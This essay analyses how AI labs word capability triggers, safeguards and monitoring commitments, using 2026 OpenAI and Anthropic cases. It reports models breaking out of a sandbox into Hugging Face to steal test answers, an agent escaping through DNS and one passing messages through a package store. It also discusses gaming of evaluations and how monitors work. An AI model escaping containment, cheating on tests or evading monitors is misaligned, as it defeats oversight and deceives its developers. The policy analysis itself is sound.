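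Two to eight hours was a demanding range in 2024. In November 2026, METR researchers reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A checkpoint fixed in 2024 is unlikely to distinguish between leading models for long. As algorithms improve, a compute threshold tends to miss more of the models it should catch, whereas a benchmark threshold eventually tends to catch all models, including harmless ones. A company will be quicker to amend the benchmark threshold.

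A numerical trigger also gives a company a reason to want a low test score, whereas it would want a high one for advertising. It can get a low score without cheating, because the score depends heavily on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model solves each task 20 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent. With one attempt per task it scores about 20 per cent, far below a 50 per cent trigger. With ten attempts, and credit if any of them works, it scores 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. A drafter who writes only "50 per cent" therefore leaves the result to whoever chooses the number of attempts. The text should specify that number, along with the edition of the test, the tools the model may use and who does the prompting. Each addition makes the trigger harder to game but more likely to become outdated as testing methods change.

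### Testing intervals

A developer can also promise to test on a schedule. In 2023 Anthropic committed to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training. Effective compute adjusts the operation count for better algorithms, so it corrects the staleness described above. At sixfold algorithmic gains a year, a developer that never added a chip would reach a fourfold increase in about nine months. But effective compute is harder for outsiders to check. They can try to estimate operations from chips and time, but the adjustment for algorithms relies on research that the developer keeps private.

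The deadline in the promise needs no such adjustment, because anyone who has the dates can tell whether the company met it. In October 2024, reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It said that the delay posed minimal risk and that it had used the extra days to improve the tests. If so, meeting the deadline would have meant a worse test, which makes the deadline a clear example of an over-inclusive rule.

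The same review described a less visible lapse. Anthropic thought it could have drawn slightly better performance from the model on some evaluations with standard techniques, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. It judged that its models were still well short of the thresholds. A weak test matters far more than a late one for judging whether a model is dangerous, but an outsider checking only test dates would not have found this lapse. A developer can also meet a required testing interval with a hurried test on the last permitted day, which counts as much as a careful one.

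Anthropic later lengthened the interval to six months. Fixed intervals also become outdated, because what matters is how much models change between tests. If the length of task a model can complete doubled every four months, for example, it would grow about 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. A drafter who wants a constant amount of change between tests would have to shorten the interval as progress speeds up, which is when a company's testers are busiest.

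### Pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the developer trains it to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. The loss is the model's average surprise per token on text it has not seen. Surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is small. If four tokens in a row had probabilities of ½, ¼, ½ and ¼, the surprises would be 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss would be their average, 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 2.83, which means the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is another name for loss.

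In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of log-perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed the measure as a shared yardstick. He argued that most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, and that surprising new ones appear mainly as prediction improves. A drafter who uses log-perplexity instead of benchmarks therefore doesn't have to guess which dangerous ability will come first. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.70, but said he did not know what they would be. He also expected current methods of auditing models to work less well by then.

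Pachocki therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The proposal is only partly a rule so far, because Pachocki gave a range in which he expects new abilities but did not fix the first limit, and someone would still have to decide whether a new monitor was good enough to count.

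Eight days later, *People must remain in control of the future*, a follow-up by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, set out the principles that limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people should evolve, and that developers should show their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each successive capability threshold. It referred to perplexity but gave no figure. In a commentary, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the follow-up a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh on a statement of principles, but no outsider could prove that a developer had breached principles worded like this.

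Even a definite figure would need a common unit. The forum writer Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's software cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 12. A developer that divides the passage into 10 tokens would report a loss of 1.2 per token, and one that divides it into 15 would report 0.8, which would look much closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters in a shared text would largely solve this, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought that a third party could put together such a dataset fairly easily. The third party would also need access to each model as it stood after pretraining, which companies seldom release.

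Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and then listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. One is that loss does not reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks.

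| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points, and Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index had risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so loss missed roughly a year and a half of progress. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper one. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, in OpenAI's own record, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Loss has improved quickly since, which is a fair argument for watching it now, but a limit written in 2023 would have had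 almost no change in loss to detect until then.

The other two drawbacks concern how companies would react. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Kaplan's reasoning. A developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so easily avoid the limit. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and Kaplan cited evidence that flawed ones had contributed to recent incidents.

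Larsen and colleagues gave an extreme example of how a company could game a trigger based on a model's loss. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives probability zero to any token containing it, so its loss becomes infinite at the first such token. It could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but other changes are harder to classify. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at a time, or change how it divides text into tokens, and have good technical reasons for doing so. Larsen and colleagues proposed that auditors read the training code and data, and also give the model a short round of extra training to bring out any ability the company had hidden.

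Larsen and colleagues also warned that researchers would keep discovering better methods while the limit held, and that the company could use them all at once when the limit was lifted or broken. The methods might also be stolen in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still favoured the proposal because they thought a concrete metric was harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and that an incomplete standard could be extended later.

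Larsen and colleagues agree with Kaplan that a limit on loss would miss reinforcement learning, but they disagree with him about how much that matters. They expect the benefit of any shared standard to outweigh the chance that it crowds out better ones. Kaplan's objection, if right, is more serious, because a rule that pushes companies toward a riskier kind of training could leave people less safe than no rule. It is uncertain how far companies would shift, since reinforcement learning already brings such large gains that they may be doing nearly as much of it as they can.

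Kaplan proposed supplementing a cap on loss with three other measures. Developers would measure a model's overall capability after all its training, with a number such as the Epoch index. They would also test directly whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the results for models that the public cannot use. Kaplan linked these measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which companies would wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research.

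These measures track the dangers more closely than loss does, but they are harder to define and verify. The capability index has the same weaknesses as benchmarks, including a company's interest in a low score. A test of evasion measures the danger itself, but its result depends on which monitor the model faces and how hard the testers try to make it evade detection. A waiting period is simple to state, but only insiders know when training ended and what the model has been doing since.

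The speed-up of research is the hardest to reduce to a number. METR spent part of 2026 trying to judge it at Anthropic, with unusually good access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Anthropic had also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A trigger such as "AI doubles the pace of our research" would look like a rule, but the people applying it would have to decide what counts as doubling, and the public would see few of their reasons.

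## Writing a qualitative trigger

A trigger written in words can describe the danger itself, so it still works when training gets cheaper or a test gets too easy. But someone has to decide whether a model fits the description. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves that decision to people and uses numbers only as evidence. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores suggesting that a model may fit the description. An internal group of leaders then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and OpenAI's top management can accept or reject its recommendation.

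### Marking the words that need judgment

A drafter can check a qualitative trigger by underlining every term on which two honest assessors might disagree. The definition of "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of cybersecurity risk, contains many such terms. A model reaches this level if it can develop working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels", meaning attacks through flaws that the software's makers don't know about, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention". It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

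"Many" could mean three systems or three hundred. Software is hardened when its makers have added protections, but neither condition lists which protections count. It is unclear whether "without human intervention" allows people to choose the target and supply its source code. "All severity levels" is the oddest term, because read literally it excludes a model that can exploit only the most severe flaws.

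Drafters often explain a trigger's purpose beside it, which helps people interpret vague terms, as long as nobody can mistake the explanation for another condition. In a table in OpenAI's framework, the safeguards column says that a model at the lower level, "High", needs protections against misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use. The risk column describes the danger "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without direction. In February 2026, critics said that OpenAI had skipped those protections for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI answered that they applied only to models with long-range autonomy, which this one had not shown (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...*). OpenAI could have prevented the dispute by putting every condition in the trigger.

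Anthropic's threshold for AI research looks more precise. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a model meets it if it can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. It replaced two older thresholds, one for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher and one for "dramatic acceleration" in the rate of effective scaling. Anthropic had already been using the two-years-in-one formula to interpret the second, so the revision wrote that interpretation into the policy.

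The formula fixes the period and the ratio, but leaves open what counts as progress and how much of it to credit to the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress means growth in effective compute, and that effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024. A company that makes two years of progress in one has then achieved a hundredfold gain, ten times the usual amount. But if it also bought five times as many chips as usual, the model accounts for only a factor of two. Whether the company has crossed the threshold therefore depends on an estimate of how much progress it would have made that year without the model.

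OpenAI avoids some of this in its Critical level for AI self-improvement. One way to reach that level is to produce a new generation of model, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Outsiders can get some idea of the pace from release dates. But OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and it could confirm the acceleration only months after it began. Its leading indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", could apply sooner but is much vaguer. The two companies' thresholds also differ, so a twofold speed-up might cross Anthropic's but fall far short of OpenAI's.

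Both companies measure research speed against past years, which gives them a fixed baseline like the 2021 one in OpenAI's biology trigger. The word "hardened" has no date attached, so if defenders use AI to fix their software, a model will need more skill to meet the same trigger in 2027 than in 2023. A moving baseline seems right for cybersecurity, where the danger depends on the defences in use at the time, but a drafter should choose it deliberately.

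### The Astra finding

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to their test. Nolan asked outside experts whether this met the Critical wording. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought it did on a plain reading. He added that "all severity levels" was open to dispute, since it might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives control of an operating system's core. That doubt affects only the exploit condition. Under the attack condition, the dispute would be about whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the method was novel.

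OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It had classed GPT-5.6 Sol as High because, it reported, the model could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in testing. According to OpenAI, the model found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox but built no complete exploit "under the conditions tested"; the break-in happened under other conditions.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the break-in. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It cited expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days, but published no scores. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, said Astra was already under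 the strictest security controls because it "may have" Critical capability.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. That score was weak evidence because the trigger is about unknown flaws, and Astra may have seen some of the old ones in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two zero-days during the test.

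The strongest evidence came from longer experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described them two days later, when the company released the model. Experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

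The table sets this evidence against the terms of the exploit condition.

| Term | Evidence for it | What an assessor still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| All severity levels | Escape from the browser's protections, full control of an operating system | Whether these two stand for the whole range |
| Many | One browser and one operating system in the long experiments, plus zero-days in other tests | How many are enough |
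| Hardened | Success against the browser's official stable release | Whether standard protections are enough |
| Critical systems | Widely deployed software | Whether wide use makes a system critical |
| Without human intervention | Experts gave no ideas | Whether sending Astra back to a better-protected version counts |

*Path to Astra* quotes both conditions without specifying which one Astra met. Its summary resembles the exploit condition but is easier to satisfy, because it drops "all severity levels" and "critical" and changes "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". This small reinterpretation made OpenAI more cautious, since it brought the model under stricter controls. A company could also reinterpret a condition to keep a model out of them.

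Outsiders could not have made the August finding because they had neither the model nor any scores. By September, they could follow OpenAI's reasoning, but they could not repeat its main experiments because OpenAI withheld the names of the affected products while their makers fixed the flaws.

Two reports by Irregular, a security company that tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation, give some idea of what an outsider with access would have concluded. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in a database system and a mobile device. But it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target, and its browser exploit worked with a protective layer switched off. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found "clear limitations against hardened targets"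 in that model. Someone with only these two reports might well have classed both models as High.

The two sets of results are compatible. A trigger about what a model "can" do requires only that the model succeed under some conditions, and OpenAI let Astra run for more than a day with up to 64 helper agents. I expect most neutral assessors would accept the finding, but they would be relying on experiments that OpenAI designed, ran and described.

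### The zone of ambiguity

Astra's status was uncertain for 25 days, but the uncertainty in biology has lasted much longer. Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards for some models in May 2025. By February 2026, its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

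Slow studies can confirm that a current model is dangerous, but can hardly ever clear one. Suppose a trial takes eight months and a developer releases a new model every two. By the end, the model in the trial is four releases old. If it helped amateurs, the newest model probably does too. If it didn't, we learn little about the newest model. A trigger that requires proof of danger would therefore take effect eight months late, and one that stays on until there is proof of safety might never switch off.

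Anthropic chose to apply the safeguards without proof of danger. It found that its uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act, because a danger that can't be ruled out gives them less reason to act than one that has been demonstrated.

OpenAI made a similar choice for Astra and published the numbers. It ran four tests for the High level in biology, each with a threshold based on how well human experts do. Because Astra refuses some questions about dangerous subjects, OpenAI also calculated each score with refusals counted as correct answers.

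| Test | OpenAI's line | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two tests on its unadjusted scores and three after the adjustment, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The hands-on test went from a fail to a pass only because of how OpenAI counted non-responses. OpenAI also thought that two of the tests might have become too easy to be informative, so even the number of passes needs interpreting.

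### Pressure on the assessors

If the evidence is ambiguous, the assessors' wishes may affect the result. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version of Anthropic's policy, said that under the earlier versions he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. Staff understood that declaring a model above one of the higher thresholds would commit Anthropic to slow down or pause on its own, which Karnofsky thought could badly damage the company and do the public little good. Even so, he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions.

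Karnofsky had been pushing for the revision for about a year, so he had a reason to emphasise the old policy's faults. But his account is awkward for his employer, and he was close enough to the decisions to know. It is good evidence of temptation, but it gives no example of a finding that changed because of the pressure.

He used this experience to argue against harsh, automatic consequences, but it is just as good an argument against letting the company make the finding. An assessor with nothing to lose from a pause would not feel the same pressure, even if the consequence stayed in place. Anthropic's revision dropped the pause commitment but, as Williams and Freund observe, the company still sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress. The pressure should therefore persist wherever a finding would still hurt the company.

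Astra is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI did put a model in its most restrictive category. The decision that required a sacrifice came on 7 August, when OpenAI paused some of its work on the model. By the time it announced on 1 September that Astra had met the threshold, it considered the safeguards good enough for release, so the formal finding no longer prevented a launch.

### The burden of proof

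The drafter can settle many borderline cases by specifying what happens when nobody is sure whether a model has a dangerous ability. The trigger can apply once the developer has shown that the model has the ability, or for as long as the developer cannot rule it out. In most borderline cases, the developer can neither show the ability nor rule it out.

Let p be the probability that the model has the ability, D the loss from imposing the consequence on a harmless model, and M the loss from failing to impose it on a dangerous one. Imposing the consequence has an expected loss of (1 − p)D, and not imposing it has an expected loss of pM. Imposing it is therefore better when p is greater than D/(D + M).

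Suppose M is 19, extra filters cost 1, and a halt to development costs 20. The table also shows the calculation for a company that bears only a quarter of the harm.

| Consequence | Probability needed, counting all the harm | Probability needed, counting a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra filters | 5% | 17% |
| Halt to development | 51% | 81% |

At 5 per cent, the right wording is close to "cannot rule out". Even a neutral judge would need much stronger evidence to order a halt, so some of the reluctance Karnofsky described may have been reasonable. The rest comes from self-interest, which would lead the company to refuse a halt at a probability of 65 per cent, when a neutral judge would order one.

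If the harm is much larger, with M at 10,000, a neutral judge would halt development at 0.2 per cent. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so the worse the catastrophe, the smaller the share of the harm the company has to consider. This supports writing a low burden of proof into the text instead of letting the company choose one later.

OpenAI's framework requires different levels of evidence for different steps. It covers any release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, and work on safeguards starts once a system "appears likely" to cross one. Models that the company forecasts will reach Critical need extra protection during development. This sequence makes sense because less demanding steps need less evidence than more demanding ones. But the definition of Critical describes what a model "can" do without specifying how sure the assessors have to be.

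OpenAI filled that gap differently for different dangers. In cybersecurity, it acted in August because it could not rule out Critical capability. In biology, it ran four tests for the Critical level, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. Astra came closest on a test of predicting which variants of a virus's protein shell would assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical. Yet it described the tests as proxies, said that thresholds for the three new ones were difficult to set, and regards all test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. An assessor who had to rule out Critical capability might not have accepted those scores.

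No amount of testing proves that an ability is absent, so a strict reader of "cannot rule out" would apply the trigger to every new model, and a lenient one could declare the danger ruled out after a few hours of testing. The drafter has to specify what would count as ruling it out. For Astra's kind of risk, a clause might presume the ability unless a version of the model without refusals has failed against ten named systems, with at least 200 hours on each and no limit on tools. This leaves the description of the danger open but fixes the amount of work needed to dismiss it, which anyone with the test records can check. The list of systems and the 200 hours would need regular updating, since a faster model can do more in the same time.

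OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers would have to make their safety argument even if no one had found the model dangerous. Someone would still have to judge whether the argument was good enough. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

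## Writing the safeguards and the consequences

Once a trigger applies, the developer must provide some kind of protection, which the drafter can define as a measure, a result or a process. For example, to protect a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run it), a developer could promise a measure, such as ensuring that no employee acting alone can copy them, or a result, such as a low risk of theft. It could also promise a process, such as writing down how a theft might happen, planning against it and having a senior manager sign the plan.

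Each of these can be a rule or a standard, as some invented promises show.

| What the promise names | As a rule | As a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Two people approve every copy of the weights | Access controls are appropriate |
| Result | Hired attackers get past the filters in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts | Safeguards make misuse unlikely |
| Process | The developer writes a safety argument 30 days before release and answers objections in writing | The developer manages the risk with care |

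### When each form works

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) studied laws on food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. They suggest that when a regulator can measure results, it can require them and let each firm find the cheapest way to achieve them. If results are hard to measure but the firms are much alike and a good safeguard exists, the regulator can require that safeguard. If results are hard to measure and the firms differ too much for one safeguard to fit them all, a process requirement is suitable. For example, an inspector can't see bacteria in meat and no two plants are laid out alike, so American regulators make each plant find and control the points where contamination could get in.

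In the 2001 version of the article, Coglianese and Lazer described a process requirement as moving discretion from the regulator to the firm. Someone then has to supervise how the firm uses that discretion. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash describe a government that directs firms to regulate themselves but keeps the power to judge whether their management is adequate.

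California's Senate Bill 53 has only part of this arrangement, since each developer chooses its own thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. OpenAI described some practices in its Preparedness Framework as going beyond what the law requires. Regulators probably cannot enforce a safeguard that appears only among those extra practices.

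*Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces requirements based on results back to the Code of Hammurabi, the Babylonian law that condemned a builder to death if his house fell down and killed its owner, whatever method he had used. This works when everyone can see the collapse and the builder is there to punish. But a promise about the results of AI safeguards needs a test that predicts them, because it would be too late to learn from a catastrophe that the safeguards were poor.

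Firms then learn to pass the test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only during it. Coglianese's later work on the limits of performance standards dealt with this kind of cheating. An AI model may recognise a test even if nobody programmed it to. OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card that the model's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment evaluations can show.

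The conditions of a safeguard test matter as much as the pass mark. If a filter blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries a hundred times has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. A drafter who wants the safeguard to stop determined attackers therefore has to specify how many attempts the test allows.

When a company writes its own commitment, the question is whether its next models will be like its current ones, rather than whether firms are alike. The answer varies by safeguard.

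| Safeguard | Can anyone measure the result in advance? | Will a measure known today keep working? | Form that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against misuse | Partly, by paying people to attack them | Not for long, because attackers adapt | A result, with the test conditions written in |
| Protection of the weights | Hardly, because nobody may notice a theft | Mostly, because much of it is ordinary computer security | Named measures |
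| Control of a misaligned model | Hardly, because the model may behave better when tested | In part; isolation should still help | A process, plus the measures already known |

### What Anthropic's safety levels produced

OpenAI's 2025 framework and Anthropic's earlier policies both commit to a result. OpenAI promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic promised to keep risks below "acceptable levels". OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It did not define how unlikely such harm has to be, so one reader might accept a yearly chance of one in a thousand while another might insist on one in a million.

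Anthropic used its AI Safety Levels to turn the general result into specific requirements. It wrote these in detail up to the third level and hardly at all beyond it. Karnofsky, who spent much of 2025 helping to apply the levels, has described the results of both the detailed and the sparse parts.

The best outcome was better filters against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The third level required strong resistance to jailbreaks for a few dangerous uses, mainly chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky agrees with Anthropic that the policy led to better filters, but he gives more credit to its effect on people other than the researchers. Engineers had to build the filters into live products and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and partners selling the models on their own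 platforms had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal backed by the company's leaders gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky is still unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

The security requirement worked less well because staff disagreed about whether the weights had to be safe even from a skilled employee with authorised access. Karnofsky considers this stricter reading unrealistic in the time available, and thinks Anthropic probably met the looser one even without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems.

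Such a limit works because weights are large. To take illustrative figures, a 2-terabyte file can be copied out in about three minutes at 10 gigabytes a second, but takes more than two days at 10 megabytes a second, which gives the security team time to notice. Karnofsky thought the limit was a reasonable bet, but worried that focusing on weights drew effort away from duller improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. A commitment that names a result can therefore cause trouble even when the people applying it are sincere. Stating whether insiders counted would have removed the ambiguity, but not the risk that Anthropic had picked the wrong priority.

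Staff had no workable plan for meeting the fourth and fifth levels, which they understood to require protection against theft by state-backed programmes. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be the same. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement did not come into force soon.

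He concluded that a target drives work best when it is ambitious but achievable, and that Anthropic had based its higher levels on what would make the risk low, without asking whether anyone could meet them. This explains what motivates staff better than it explains what a safeguard is for, since a company may meet an achievable target and still leave the public exposed. If nobody knows how to protect the weights of a very dangerous model, that may be the most important fact about the model, and setting an achievable target can hide it.

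### Safeguards written after the trigger

Instead of listing safeguards for models at Critical, its highest level, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends when the company has written the safeguards down, which could be months before it has built them. Elsewhere the framework does require safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but this again requires a result without giving a test for it.

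The clause mattered on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, and that it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. This was not a complete halt, since Astra training that met the new requirements continued, but OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical.

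OpenAI's 18 August account was much more exact than the framework. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The time limit puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue and makes pausing the default when nobody is sure.

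OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. It was right to report this as an estimate and not to promise it. Auditors could easily check a promise to use 20 per cent, but the company could keep that promise with a wasteful monitor and would break it with a better one that used 5 per cent. The scope of the monitoring requirement is a better example for drafters. It covered reinforcement learning training and evaluations whenever these involved tools and a model of "Sol capability or higher". Naming a model sets a fixed baseline, although someone still has to decide which new models match it.

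On 20 September, a model got past these defences. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an agent working on a training task used a badly configured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. If the 30-minute limit applied to this alert, staff overran it by about two hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

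Eight days after the incident, OpenAI published guidelines for training runs. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a run must pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That rule would probably not have helped on 20 September, when someone was looking at the alert within minutes. A deadline for acknowledging an alert is much easier to meet than one for resolving it, so a drafter who wants the work to stop should set a deadline for resolving the alert.

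OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a stricter arrangement. According to 日本時事新聞, the system now stops a job automatically when the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. After any halt order, a central "Control Room" stops the model's output within 35 seconds. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no off switch. Output also stops if the Control Room fails.

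The 35-second promise is precise, but it covers only the last step. If staff spent most of the two and a half hours in September deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little time, and the automatic stop is the more important change. Many agents running at once can also do a lot of work in 35 seconds. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem, and that many agents could do about 97 hours of combined work in that time.

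These months also show why a developer might wait to specify measures. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models used an internal service for storing software packages to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate, and reached the internet through it. A drafter in 2025 was unlikely to have listed that service. In September the route was DNS. A required result such as "no model in training can reach the internet" covers both routes, while a list of measures blocks only those that people have thought of. OpenAI can also test that result, and does so by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

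A named safeguard can also become less effective while the company keeps its promise to use it. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools by outside customers, but reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could have kept a promise to monitor every session while learning less from each one. It now measures, during training and before release, how easy a model is to monitor, so it tracks a result as well as applying the safeguard.

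Waiting to specify safeguards can make warnings easier to dismiss. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees told executives months before the break-in that security was inadequate. The executives answered that tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. For models at the High level, the framework required "appropriate" security controls during development, so executives could treat the warning as a difference of opinion. If the framework had named the isolation measures, the employees could have pointed to the missing one.

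They might still have lost the argument. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has since left the company. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he blames the company's culture, not a missing rule, and thinks the sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care.

### Safety cases

OpenAI's September guidelines rely mainly on process. The team behind each training run has to cover alignment training, isolation and monitoring in its safety argument. Another employee looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the team has to answer the report. Senior leaders, including the safety lead and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that undermines the argument,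 such as a new security hole, the company has to be ready to pause every run that depends on that argument.

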